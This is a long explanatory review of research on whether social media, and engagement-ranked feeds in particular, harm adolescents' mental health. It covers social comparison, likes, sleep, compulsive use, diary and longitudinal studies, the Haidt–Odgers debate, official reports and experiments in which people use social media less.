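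This route doesn't require personalised ranking. The meta-analysis of the 48 experiments cites earlier work by Gerber and colleagues in which comparison had more effect when the other person was someone close. It may not require social media either. In *Comparative effects of Facebook and conventional media on body image dissatisfaction*, Cohen and Blaszczynski (2015) randomly assigned 193 female students to see pictures of thin women from either Facebook or conventional media. The source made no difference to how strongly comparison was correlated with body image dissatisfaction.

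Ranking widens the choice of people to compare oneself with. A chronological feed would show a girl mostly her schoolmates, but a ranker trained on her watch time could show her one exceptional stranger after another. If looks followed a bell curve, the best-looking of 200 schoolmates would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, and the best-looking of a million strangers about 4.9. The size of the gap between her and the people she sees may matter. *The associations between social comparison on social media* found that more extreme upward comparisons predicted lower self-esteem in young adults. It argues that comparisons with people only slightly better off are unlikely to do much harm if comparisons with people worse off balance them.

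### Likes

Most platforms show how many people liked a post, often publicly. Lee and colleagues (2020) randomly gave 613 adolescents, with an average age of 14, either few or many likes during a staged online exchange. Those who received few likes felt more rejected and had more negative thoughts about themselves. When the team repeated the experiment with 579 adolescents, those whose peers already bullied them at school reacted most strongly.

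Teenagers seem to care about likes more than adults do. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2024) found that likes influenced young people's posting on Instagram more than adults', and in an experiment, likes also affected young people's mood more. Sherman and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 32 teenagers while they looked at a mock Instagram feed, and saw more activity in regions involved in reward when the teenagers' own photographs had many likes. This response might explain why teenagers come back to check their likes, but it isn't evidence of harm.

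Feedback can also raise self-esteem, and most of it is friendly. *Adolescents’ social media experiences and their self-esteem* (Valkenburg, 2021) reports diary research in which adolescents rated 55% of their social media experiences as positive and 18% as negative. For 78% of the adolescents, self-esteem rose after good experiences and fell after bad ones, and the size of the change depended partly on how much they based their self-esteem on their peers' approval. Removing feedback would therefore protect some teenagers from a drop in self-esteem but deprive others of a rise. Instagram began testing hidden like counts in 2019 and has let users choose whether to hide them since 2021.

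Ranking may make like counts more erratic than they would be in a chronological feed. If the software predicts that few people will react to a girl's photograph, it shows the photograph to fewer of her friends, and she gets fewer likes. She can't tell whether her friends disliked the picture or never saw it. This follows from how rankers work, but the experiments with staged likes did not test it.

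### Lost sleep and lost time

An app can affect mood by keeping people awake, even if it shows them nothing upsetting. Baum and colleagues (2014) had 50 healthy adolescents spend 6.5 hours a night in bed for five nights and 10 hours a night for another five. During the short-sleep period they were more anxious, angry and tired, though they did not rate themselves as more depressed.

It is less certain whether social media causes the short nights. Scott, Biello and Woods (2019) studied nearly 12,000 British adolescents aged 13 to 15. Those who used social media for at least five hours a day had about twice the odds of falling asleep after 11 pm on school nights as average users. But some teenagers may use their phones because they can't sleep. Brosnan and colleagues (2024) filmed the evenings of 79 New Zealanders aged 11 to 14, which avoided relying on memory. Screen use in the two hours before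 bed had little association with how long they slept, but screen use in bed was associated with less sleep, particularly when it was interactive, as in gaming.

Time on an app also replaces other activities, and the harm depends on which ones. Someone who would otherwise have watched television probably loses little by scrolling, while someone who would have gone to football practice may lose exercise and company.

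Ranking probably contributes to lost sleep by removing the natural end of a visit. A girl who follows 150 people could catch up with their posts and reach something she had already seen, but she will never reach the end of a feed of strangers' videos. She might lose interest if an endless feed were in random order, so the supply and the ranking work together to keep her watching. However, group chats also keep teenagers up, even though their messages aren't ranked.

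### Compulsive use, and whether to call it addiction

Compulsive use is use that a person tries and fails to limit. It could harm her by taking up her time, but the failure may also hurt in itself. She might feel guilty about an evening she meant to spend on homework, and enjoy the videos less. Irmer and Schmiedek tested this in their 2023 study by asking children whether social media got in the way of their other goals. Children who said it did showed no stronger daily link between use and self-worth or mood than the others. This is evidence against the idea, though two weeks of diaries from 200 children could miss a modest difference.

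People often call such use addiction, but psychiatrists have not agreed that it is. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, classifies gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction and lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Neither manual has a diagnosis for social media use. To be diagnosed with gaming disorder under the ICD-11, a person must have lost control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other activities and continue despite harm. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year. Most people who scroll for longer than they meant to would not meet comparable criteria.

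In the absence of a diagnosis, researchers use questionnaires adapted from those for other addictions. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale asks about six symptoms:

- thinking about social media a lot
- feeling an urge to use it more and more
- using it to forget problems
- failing to cut down
- becoming restless without it
- letting it damage work or studies

Critics reply that questions like these can make almost any absorbing activity look like a disorder. Satchell and colleagues (2020) made this point with a similar questionnaire about spending time with friends offline. Of their 807 respondents, 69% met the usual kind of cut-off for addiction.

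Estimates of social media addiction depend heavily on the wording of the question and the cut-off. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) asked 380 adult Instagram users in the United States whether they felt addicted to the app. Some 18% agreed at least somewhat, but only 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. In a second experiment, people who had just thought about their own use as an addiction felt less able to control it, so the label itself may do some harm. Problematic use looks more common among adolescents. In a 2022 World Health Organization survey across 44 countries and regions, 11% of those aged 11 to 15 reported at least six of nine symptoms, the threshold for problematic use.

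A figure of 2% is compatible with the estimate by Allcott and colleagues that self-control problems cause 31% of use, because their definition of addiction doesn't require illness. A company could waste a lot of its users' time even if hardly any of them qualified for a diagnosis.

Researchers generally find that poor wellbeing is more strongly linked to symptoms of problematic use than to hours of use. Part of the difference arises because the questionnaires count using social media to escape bad feelings as a symptom. A teenager who reports this symptom has already reported bad feelings, so she is likely to score low on a wellbeing scale too.

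Compulsive checking can develop without a ranked feed, for example when someone keeps looking for a reply to a message. Personalised ranking could make it worse by showing people items that leave them wanting more, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, but the questionnaires don't show whether a girl who can't stop is using a video feed or a group chat.

### One hundred evenings

Through any of these routes, the same hour online could harm one teenager and help another, so the average effect could be near zero. In *The effect of social media on well‑being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) questioned adolescents six times a day for a week to try to tell these groups apart. In a later three-week study, Beyens's team classed 28% of adolescents as negatively affected, 26% as positively affected and nearly half as more or less unaffected.

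Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed study of this kind, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*. Between January and May 2023, they sent 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 a questionnaire at 8:30 every evening for 100 days, and received 44,211 responses. Participants reported how long they had spent that day on their three main platforms, checking their phone's record if possible. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how happy they had felt, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends. The researchers compared each person's days of heavier and lighter use, with a statistical model that adjusted for how the person had felt the day before.

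On average, adolescents were less happy, had lower self-esteem and felt less close to friends on days of heavier use, with coefficients of −0.08, −0.09 and −0.06 respectively. Van der Wal and colleagues classed a person's own coefficient as negative if it was below −0.05 and positive if it was above 0.05. By that rule, self-esteem was lower on days of heavier use for 72% of adolescents, higher for 8% and about the same for 20%. For 60%, at least two of the three measures were lower and none was higher, while nearly 14% had both negative and positive coefficients.

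The results differed sharply between platforms. The table gives the percentage of each platform's users who showed each pattern on days when they used that platform more.

| | Lower on two or three measures | Lower on one | No link | Higher on one | Higher on two or three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 71% | 13% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| YouTube | 67% | 12% | 8% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
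| Instagram | 51% | 26% | 15% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Snapchat | 8% | 7% | 10% | 21% | 46% | 9% |
| WhatsApp | 5% | 5% | 10% | 46% | 21% | 13% |

TikTok, YouTube and Instagram show users a great deal of ranked video from strangers, whereas teenagers use Snapchat and WhatsApp largely to message people they know. If use of the first group were linked to lower mood or self-esteem than use of the second, that would be roughly what one would expect if ranked feeds did harm. It would also be evidence against lost time as the main explanation, since an hour on WhatsApp takes as much time from other activities as an hour on TikTok. But the two groups differ in much more than ranking, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the order of the videos from the effects of the videos themselves or the pleasure of hearing from a friend.

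The percentages also make the effects sound more alarming than they are. Based on the spread of the answers, a day with about 97 more minutes of social media than usual went with a self-esteem score about 1.7 points lower out of 100. The study could class someone as negatively affected after a drop of less than one point. If every adolescent had the average coefficient of −0.09, the study would have classed all of them as negatively affected, so the 72% figure is compatible with a small effect that most people share.

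The estimates for individual teenagers are also imprecise. With about 92 evenings per person, a coefficient estimated from one teenager's data alone would have a margin of error of about ±0.2, four times the cut-off. The statistical model reduces this noise by pulling each estimate towards the group average, which here is on the negative side of the cut-off.

A bigger problem is that the study can't establish cause and effect. Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that a footnote calls the study descriptive, although its conclusions describe social media as a contributor to mental health problems. A teenager who has had a miserable day at school may spend the evening on TikTok because of it, and one who has just made up with her best friend will have more to say on WhatsApp. The model did not include the day's other events, so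 it can't rule out either explanation.

This study found many more negative results than the earlier one by Beyens's team. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that good and bad associations cancelled out in the earlier study because it combined Instagram with Snapchat and WhatsApp. The earlier study also asked about the past hour, while the newer one asked people to look back on a whole day. Regret may take a few hours to set in, but tired people may also remember the worst part of the day best.

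A teenager also may not stay in the same group. *Changing or stable?* compared person-by-person results from two rounds of diaries. The correlation between a person's first and second results was only 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends. Part of that instability is presumably noise, and part may be real change in what adolescents do online. Either way, it would be premature to sort children by whether they can use social media safely.

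### Who is more vulnerable?

There is less evidence than many people assume that feeds harm girls more than boys. Girls made up 61% of the mostly negative group in the 100-day study, compared with 55% of all participants, but no two groups differed reliably in their share of girls. The meta-analysis of 48 experiments also found no difference by sex, and Irmer and Schmiedek found none in their diary data. In their 2026 analysis, however, girls reported more upward comparisons than boys. Girls might therefore be worse off because they compare themselves more often, even if each comparison hurts boys just as much.

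The effect of age is harder to judge because few experiments include children. Participants in the meta-analysis were 22 years old on average, and only two of the 43 experiments that Fioravanti and colleagues reviewed used adolescents. The meta-analysis found no effect of age but could easily have missed one.

There is better evidence that feeds have more effect on people who are already vulnerable. Idealised images had more effect on people at risk of an eating disorder, and getting few likes had more effect on bullied adolescents. *Depressive Symptoms Amplify the Impact of Feeling Supported or Ignored by Friends* (Janssen, van der Wal and Beyens) reports that online support and neglect both matter more to adolescents with more depressive symptoms, so these adolescents may also lose more by leaving the platform.

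*A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studied the same 479 Dutch adolescents, about 17% of whom were clinically depressed. The depressed adolescents posted as often and scrolled for as long as the others, but reported feeling twice as insecure.

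## Is social media use linked to worse mental health in adolescents?

On average, adolescents who spend many hours a day on social media report more symptoms of depression and anxiety than those who spend little time on it. Researchers rarely dispute this, but they disagree about how big the difference is, whether social media causes it, and how sure anyone needs to be before acting on it.

The argument reached the general public in 2024, when the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller that blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among young people. In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review for *Nature*, the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that the book's main claim "is not supported by science" and might distract people from the real causes of the rise.

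### Is it unsafe, and did it cause the rise?

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, argue that people have been treating two separate questions as one. The product safety question is whether ordinary use today puts a young person at substantially higher risk of mental health problems, or regularly exposes them to direct harms such as sexual extortion. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the later increases in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm in many Western countries.

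Social media could harm adolescents who use it even if something else caused a wider rise in mental health problems. It might also have made a whole generation lonelier, including those who never opened an account, if teenagers stopped meeting in person because everyone had moved online. A survey comparing heavy users with light users would miss that effect.

Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is not safe for adolescents and that it was plausibly a substantial contributor to the historical rise in their mental health problems. They offer seven lines of evidence. Three are what they call testimony, from young people, from the parents, teachers and clinicians around them, and from the companies' own staff and documents. The other four are surveys taken at a single time, surveys that follow the same people for years, experiments in which people cut down on social media, and natural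 experiments such as the arrival of broadband.

They present all this as a prosecution and ask readers to judge it as a civil jury would, on the preponderance of the evidence, which means deciding whether a claim is more likely true than not. They reject the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt because they think wrongly judging social media safe would do more harm than wrongly judging it unsafe. The first mistake would leave millions of children with avoidable illness, while the second would make children wait until 16 for an account.

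The claim that teenagers would lose little from restrictions is an odd argument for the civil standard of "more likely than not". Haidt and Rausch themselves explain that civil courts use that standard because neither mistake is consistently worse than the other. If teenagers would lose little, the bar should be lower, and if they would lose a lot, it should be higher. The choice of standard therefore depends on a prior view about what they would lose. Haidt and Rausch do mention in a note that parents and legislators often act on credible evidence of possible harm.

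Their claim about depression and anxiety mainly concerns heavy users (five or more hours a day), especially girls. By their figures, the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media, including about two on YouTube. Their main evidence is a 2019 study by Kelly and colleagues of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed, by the study's criteria, as girls who used it for less than one. In the same data, the ratio was 2.45 for adolescents who slept less than seven hours a night, and 1.22 for those in the poorest fifth of families compared with the richest fifth.

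The ratio for heavy use is much higher than the ratio for poverty, but Haidt and Rausch calculated both by dividing one percentage by another, without adjusting for other differences between the groups. For example, the girls who scroll for five hours may well also be the ones who sleep badly.

### A small correlation and a doubled risk

Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found that social media use correlated with depression at r = 0.13 and with anxiety at r = 0.18. A correlation of 0.15, between those two values, has a square of 0.0225, so hours of use would account for only about 2% of the variation in symptoms.

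Now suppose that hours and symptoms both follow bell curves and that 150 of every 1,000 adolescents score above some cut-off for depression. With a correlation of 0.15, the numbers come out like this:

| | Lightest-using fifth | Middle three-fifths | Heaviest-using fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Number above the cut-off | 21 | 89 | 40 |
| Share above the cut-off | 10% | 15% | 20% |

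Heavy users are almost twice as likely as light users to score above the cut-off. Haidt and Rausch consider gaps like this comparable to other public health risks that governments act on. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, the best-known sceptics about the size of the link, have called such associations too small to warrant a change in policy. The table partly supports their view, since 80% of heavy users are below the cut-off and 110 of the 150 adolescents above it are not heavy users. A school counsellor could therefore infer very little about a pupil's mental health from screen time alone.

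Suppose also that heavy users cut down to the level of light users and their rate of depression fell to match. The number above the cut-off would drop from 150 to about 130 in 1,000. Among the 43 million Americans aged 10 to 19, this modest change in the rate would mean more than 800,000 fewer cases.

All of this assumes that the hours cause the symptoms, which the correlation can't show. A hidden common cause wouldn't have to be very strong to explain a correlation this small. If conflict at home correlated at 0.39 with both hours online and depression, it would produce a correlation of 0.15 between them (0.39 × 0.39) even if neither affected the other.

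### Blended and unblended results

In a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain, Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology use explained just 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Eating potatoes explained about as much, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. Researchers who analyse big surveys have to choose which questions count as technology use, which count as wellbeing and which background differences to adjust for. Four measures of use, ten of wellbeing and two sets of adjustments allow 80 different analyses, and a researcher can report whichever supports a favourite theory. Orben and Przybylski instead ran a very large number of the defensible combinations and looked at the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis.

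A figure of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. In 2022, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the same data with the same code, but restricted the analysis to social media and to symptoms of anxiety and depression. The typical association for girls was about 0.20, which would explain about 4% of the variation. For boys it was only 0.04. Haidt and Rausch say that the original analysis combined unlike things. Its measures of wellbeing included whether a child shares toys readily and is "generally obedient", which have little to do with depression.

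They make the same criticism of Hancock's team, whose main result was a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a measure of wellbeing that combined anxiety and depression with social wellbeing. If heavy users are more anxious but also feel closer to their friends, the two can cancel out in the combined score.

Haidt's side makes its strongest claim about depression in girls, and a study of obedience in boys doesn't test that claim. It is therefore fair to narrow the analysis to depression in girls, although narrowing to wherever the link is strongest is normally bad practice. The narrower result can't support broad statements about adolescents, however, because the link almost disappears for boys. The blended result is still useful to a parent who wants to know whether social media is bad for a child on balance, since that parent has good reason to count friendships as well as anxiety.

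Other surveys also find that the type of use matters. In *Does gender matter?*, social media use was associated with more symptoms of anxiety and depression in girls, and symptoms increased more steeply at higher levels of use. Adolescents who used social media more to socialise had fewer symptoms, and this was especially true of boys.

### Does heavy use come first?

Following the same adolescents for years can help separate cause from effect. If heavy social media use causes depression, a rise in an adolescent's use should tend to come before a rise in their symptoms. If depression leads to heavier use, the order should be reversed, though both effects can occur at once.

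The largest American study, *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025), supports Haidt. It used data on 11,876 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study and compared each child with their own average. When children used social media more than usual, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use.

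*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) followed 1,195 Melbourne schoolchildren, who reported their social media use every year from age 12 to 18. After adjustment for other differences, the share with high depressive symptoms a year later was 6.3 percentage points higher among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour (margin of error 2.7 to 9.9). Estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Birkbeck's *Heavy social media use in early adolescence associated with later depression* reports that, in a British cohort, pupils who already used social networking sites for over three hours a day when they began secondary school were more likely to have symptoms of depression and anxiety two years later.

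The biggest recent British study, *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), found little evidence that time on social media causes mental health problems in early adolescence. It analysed data from 25,629 pupils in #BeeWell, an annual survey of young people in Greater Manchester, using the three autumn surveys from 2021 to 2023. The pupils were 12 or 13 at the first survey. The researchers describe this finding in a PsyPost article, *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause poor mental health*. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge the result in a note and say they have asked for the data and code, which they expect to wait several months for.

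Age doesn't easily explain the conflict, because the Manchester pupils started at the age when the Melbourne study found the greatest risk. Chance is also a poor explanation for the Manchester result, because its sample was about twenty times the size of Melbourne's. The methods may matter more. Comparing each child with their own average, as Nagata's team did, rules out many fixed differences between families. But this method can't show the effect of the steady heavy use that worries Haidt, because a girl who spends six hours a day online every year never departs from her average. A study that compares heavy users with light users does include that girl, but its result may be misleading if it hasn't measured every other important way in which she differs.

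Odgers argued in 2024 that when studies find a link over time, it suggests that young people who already have problems use social media more or differently. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues, 2020), a Finnish study that followed 2,891 adolescents through five surveys, may be the best example. It found that depressive symptoms predicted small later increases in active social media use, but found no evidence that active use predicted later symptoms. Haidt and Rausch object that the study measured communication, such as emailing and messaging on WhatsApp, rather than time on social media. They also reject the other two studies Odgers cited. They say that one did not find that distress predicted later use, and that the other found this only in girls, along with some evidence that use predicted later distress.

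*Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review of six longitudinal studies in Haidt's own newsletter, After Babel, presents the debate as a choice between social media use preceding depression and distress preceding social media use. The evidence doesn't favour Odgers's 2024 version, in which only distress comes first, but it is also less consistent than Haidt and Rausch suggest when they call it "clear and consistent". Irmer and Schmiedek cite an eight-year study in which time on social media did not predict changes in an individual's depression.

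In a 2026 TED talk, summarised in UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone*, Odgers more defensibly claims that long-term studies do not show social media use to be a "major" cause of symptoms in teenagers. Whether the Melbourne figure of 6.3 in 100 fits this claim depends on what counts as major.

### The trouble with counting hours

Most of these studies ask adolescents how long they spend on social media, and adolescents are bad at estimating it. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), the next chapter of the same World Happiness Report, lists this among several reasons for doubt. Time online also replaces time asleep or with friends, so a study that measures only screen time can't separate the effects of screen use from the effects of losing sleep or time with friends.

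Random errors in how teenagers report their social media use would make a real link with poor mental health look weaker, though sceptics usually treat bad measurement as a reason to distrust the link. If reported hours correlated at only 0.5 with actual hours, a true correlation of 0.30 with depression would show up as 0.15. Errors that aren't random could exaggerate the link, for instance if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use because they feel guilty about it. Without phone records, nobody can tell which kind of error is larger.

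Measuring hours of use also leaves out what people were doing. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski classified 355 social media studies cited in three official American reports and found that 82% did not specify a platform. In most of this literature, an hour of ranked video counts the same as an hour of messages from friends. Such research can therefore test whether social media use is associated with poor mental health, but it can hardly test whether engagement ranking has anything to do with it.

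Other parts of a teenager's life are more strongly linked to mental health than social media use is. *The Roles of Social Media Use and Friendship Quality* reports that adolescents with worse friendships had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, a significantly stronger link than the one with social media use. The University of Oxford, announcing the 2026 World Happiness Report, likewise notes that young people's ratings of their lives differ much more with their sense of belonging than with their social media use.

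The same announcement says that young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher wellbeing than those who don't use it at all. A little social media use may be good for them, but a fifteen-year-old with no accounts in the 2020s is unusual, and might have very strict parents or few friends to message. Such differences could explain why non-users report lower wellbeing, and other differences could similarly explain why heavy users do.

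### The rise since the early 2010s

Haidt and Rausch begin their historical case by noting that adolescent mental health got worse in many countries after smartphones made social media constantly available in the early 2010s. Life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, an international school survey, and rose clearly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. The covid pandemic came later, so it can't have caused either change.

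Over a longer period, however, the pattern differs between countries. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) reports that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago. In the rest of the world, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to that of adults, although social media is equally common there. Even in similar countries, the size of the fall differs. Girls' happiness fell by 1.03 points in the United States and by 0.40 in the United Kingdom, according to the Happier Lives Institute's digest of the findings, also titled *World Happiness Report 2026*. The institute notes that heavier social media use in the United States explains only a small part of this difference.

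In 2022 data from six world regions, girls who used social media for seven hours a day or more were less satisfied with life than girls who used it for under an hour, and the gap was largest in English-speaking countries. This counts against any theory in which the same hours of use do the same harm everywhere, but it is consistent with the harm depending on other circumstances. Girls in English-speaking countries may see worse content or have less company offline to fall back on, or unhappy girls there may be more likely to retreat to their phones.

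Odgers agrees that American teenagers are struggling but thinks the main causes are things other than social media. In the TED talk, Odgers dates the rise in suicide risk to the 2008 recession and calls the mental health of parents and other caregivers by far the strongest predictor of children's mental health. Between 1999 and 2020, 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs or guns. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also point to worries about the climate and the economy, and to greater awareness of mental illness, which leads to more diagnoses.

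Drug overdoses and guns could explain part of the decline in adolescent mental health in the United States, but they are unlikely to explain the decline in Western Europe. Odgers also points out that violence, drinking and pregnancy among American teenagers have fallen to record lows. Those trends don't show that anxiety has a cause other than social media, and teenagers who stay at home on their phones have fewer opportunities to drink or become pregnant.

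Haidt and Rausch argue that if social media harms people on a large enough scale, it must also affect national averages over time. They cite experiments in which people cut down on social media and their wellbeing rose by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. They calculate that on a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51, a standard deviation of 7 and a cut-off of 41 for probable depression, this gain would reduce the share of people below the cut-off from 7.7% to 5.0%, or by about a third.

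The arithmetic is right, but the result holds only if a gain among volunteers over a few weeks would also occur in everyone else and would last. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. If the true average is zero, the total gain would be zero too.

Haidt and Rausch think the true effect is larger than these experiments can show, because someone who quits alone still has friends who are online, and because children may be most sensitive during puberty. A 2022 study by Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, who are on the other side of this debate, supports the second reason. It found that links between heavy use and poor wellbeing were strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

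### What teenagers report

Haidt and Rausch treat young people's own accounts as evidence of cause and effect. They compare social media to a food allergy, where the reaction comes within minutes and people have many chances to notice the trigger, rather than to a cancer that appears decades after exposure.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,391 American teenagers in autumn 2024. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025) reports that 19% said social media hurt their mental health (25% of girls and 14% of boys), while about 10% said it helped. Half of the girls and 40% of the boys said it hurt their sleep. But 74% of the teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends, 63% said it gave them a place to show their creative side, and 34% at least sometimes used it to get information about mental health.

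Teenagers are much more likely to think social media is bad for their peers than for themselves. Some 48% said its effect on people their age was mostly negative, up from 32% in 2022, but only 14% said the same about its effect on themselves, and 28% called that effect mostly positive. Either many teenagers don't notice the harm to themselves, or they have picked up their view of their peers from the news and worried adults.

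Pew Research Center's *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) reports a newer survey of 1,458 teenagers, conducted in autumn 2025, that asked about each app separately. About six in ten users of each app said that what they saw there made no difference to how they felt about themselves. On TikTok, 15% said it made them feel better and 3% said worse. About 70% of each app's users called their experience mostly positive. But 28% of TikTok users said they spent too much time on the app, and roughly four in ten said it cut into their sleep, compared with about a quarter on Instagram or Snapchat. On Snapchat, 44% said the app helped their friendships, but about three in ten had experienced harassment there.

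If teenagers can recognise harm as easily as they recognise an allergic reaction, the 3% is hard to reconcile with Haidt and Rausch's argument. It also seems to conflict with the Dutch diary study, in which most TikTok users had lower self-esteem or mood on days when they used it more. Perhaps those dips were too small to notice, or perhaps the teenagers could tell that something other than TikTok had caused them.

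Young adults are more negative in retrospect. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 27 that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47% wished TikTok had never been invented and 50% said the same of X, but only 15% said so of YouTube. Yet YouTube looked nearly as bad as TikTok in the Dutch diaries, so how much people regret a platform evidently doesn't match how strongly it is associated with their bad days.

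Haidt and Rausch respond to teenagers' positive answers about social media by arguing that many teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. They consider a product unsafe if it harms a substantial share of its users, no matter how many others enjoy it. This is a reasonable definition of safety, but the benefits still matter when deciding whether to take the product away.

### What official reviews concluded

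Governments and professional bodies have reviewed the same research and given noticeably different advice. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared the three best-known American reports, published in 2023 and 2024. ANSES, the French food, environmental and occupational health agency, released a more recent report, *The effects of social media use on the health of adolescents* (2025), in January 2026. Belgium's Superior Health Council also lists school pressure, poverty and inequality among the causes of young people's distress (summarised in news.belgium.be, 2025).

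| Body | View of the evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| US Surgeon General | Too little evidence to conclude that social media is safe enough for children | Limit access further, including through stronger age minimums |
| American Psychological Association | Social media is not inherently good or bad for young people | Redesign platforms; parents should monitor use |
| US National Academies | Research does not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level; it can harm or help | Be cautious about strict age limits |
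| ANSES (France) | A contributory factor in anxiety and depression, but not the sole cause | Allow minors only on platforms designed to protect their health |
| Superior Health Council (Belgium) | Many causes, to which digital media may contribute | A gradual approach instead of a total ban |

The Surgeon General's and the National Academies' findings are compatible. The Surgeon General found no proof that social media is safe for adolescents, the National Academies found no proof that it harms them across the population, and thin evidence can easily produce both results. They differ over who should bear the burden of proof. Mark Zuckerberg quoted the National Academies' conclusion about the whole population in the US Senate in 2024. Haidt and Rausch point out that this conclusion concerns the historical question, and that the same report includes a long chapter on harms to individual adolescents.

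Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski blame some of the disagreement on how the three reports used their sources. The reports cited 617 academic articles, but only four appeared in all three. Only 17% of the 355 articles about social media used methods that could plausibly support causal claims. The American Psychological Association (APA) supported its statement that endless scrolling is especially risky for young people by citing a study of self-control in Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. Przybylski is a party to the dispute, and the report closest to his own view does best in this comparison, but readers can check the APA's citation themselves.

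ANSES reaches the firmest conclusion of the five on cause and effect, although it acknowledges that most of the studies it reviewed were cross-sectional and can't establish causes. It describes a vicious circle in which problematic use worsens mental health and distress leads to more use, and finds girls more affected than boys on most measures. Its main literature search ended in May 2021, so it includes little about TikTok. According to minutes ANSES (2025) published, members of its expert committee discussed whether social media might only reflect wider problems, such as bullying and the way society portrays women, then adopted the conclusions unanimously.

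The agency's summary, *Safeguard social media use to protect the health of adolescents*, calls for an end to manipulative interfaces and for limits on how far platforms amplify harmful content. Gracci (2026) notes in *Réseaux sociaux. L'interdiction aux ados peut-elle être efficace ?* that the summary did not recommend a general ban, but two weeks after its publication the French National Assembly voted to ban social media for children under 15.

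### Where the two camps part

Despite their contrasting headlines, Haidt and Odgers both think that many American teenagers are in trouble and that technology companies should be held responsible for more of what happens on their platforms. Odgers would tax the companies to pay for teachers, parks and mental health programmes. Haidt and Rausch admit that the historical question is harder to answer than the safety question. They also say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents encounter direct harms online each year, such as cyberbullying and sexual predators.

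Haidt and Rausch disagree with Odgers most sharply about what children would lose by being kept off social media. Haidt and Rausch think they would mainly have to wait until 16, which many young people say they would accept if everyone else waited too. Odgers replies that a ban would take away places where teenagers see their friends and where some escape adults who are harming them offline, and that many would get around it anyway. A ban might take a great deal from a gay fourteen-year-old with hostile parents and very little from a girl who spends her evenings comparing herself with fitness influencers. Someone thinking of the first child will want much stronger evidence before supporting a ban than someone thinking of the second.

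Researchers also disagree about how much of the mental health gap between heavy and light users would close if the heavy users cut down. Haidt and Rausch expect much of it to close, and more if everyone cut down together. Odgers expects most of it to remain, because the heavy users would still have the same troubles at home and at school. Another survey of 25,000 teenagers is unlikely to settle this unless researchers also change how much the teenagers use social media.

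## What happens when people use social media less?

In dozens of experiments, researchers have asked or paid people to use social media less, usually for a month or less. On average, people who cut back for at least a week feel slightly better than people who carry on as usual. Estimates of the gain range from almost nothing to about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD). There is very little evidence of this kind about anyone under 18.

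### What the experiments can show

In a typical trial, researchers recruit volunteers, measure their mood and randomly assign some of them to cut back on social media. A few weeks later they measure everyone's mood again. Because the assignment is random, low mood can't determine who has to cut back.

However, participants know which group they are in, and no placebo can hide this from them as it could in a drug trial. A volunteer who gives up an app for the sake of her mental health may expect to feel better and rate her mood higher as a result. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* argues that a control group told to use social media as usual does little to deal with this problem.

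A short trial can also mislead. If years of comparing herself with strangers have lowered a girl's self-esteem, three weeks off may not restore it. The first few days may also be unusually unpleasant, as they are for people who give up smoking. And participants normally quit alone, while their friends keep making plans on the app. The result may help one person decide whether to quit, but it may not show what would happen if everyone did, especially if the app is a collective trap that people stay in because others do.

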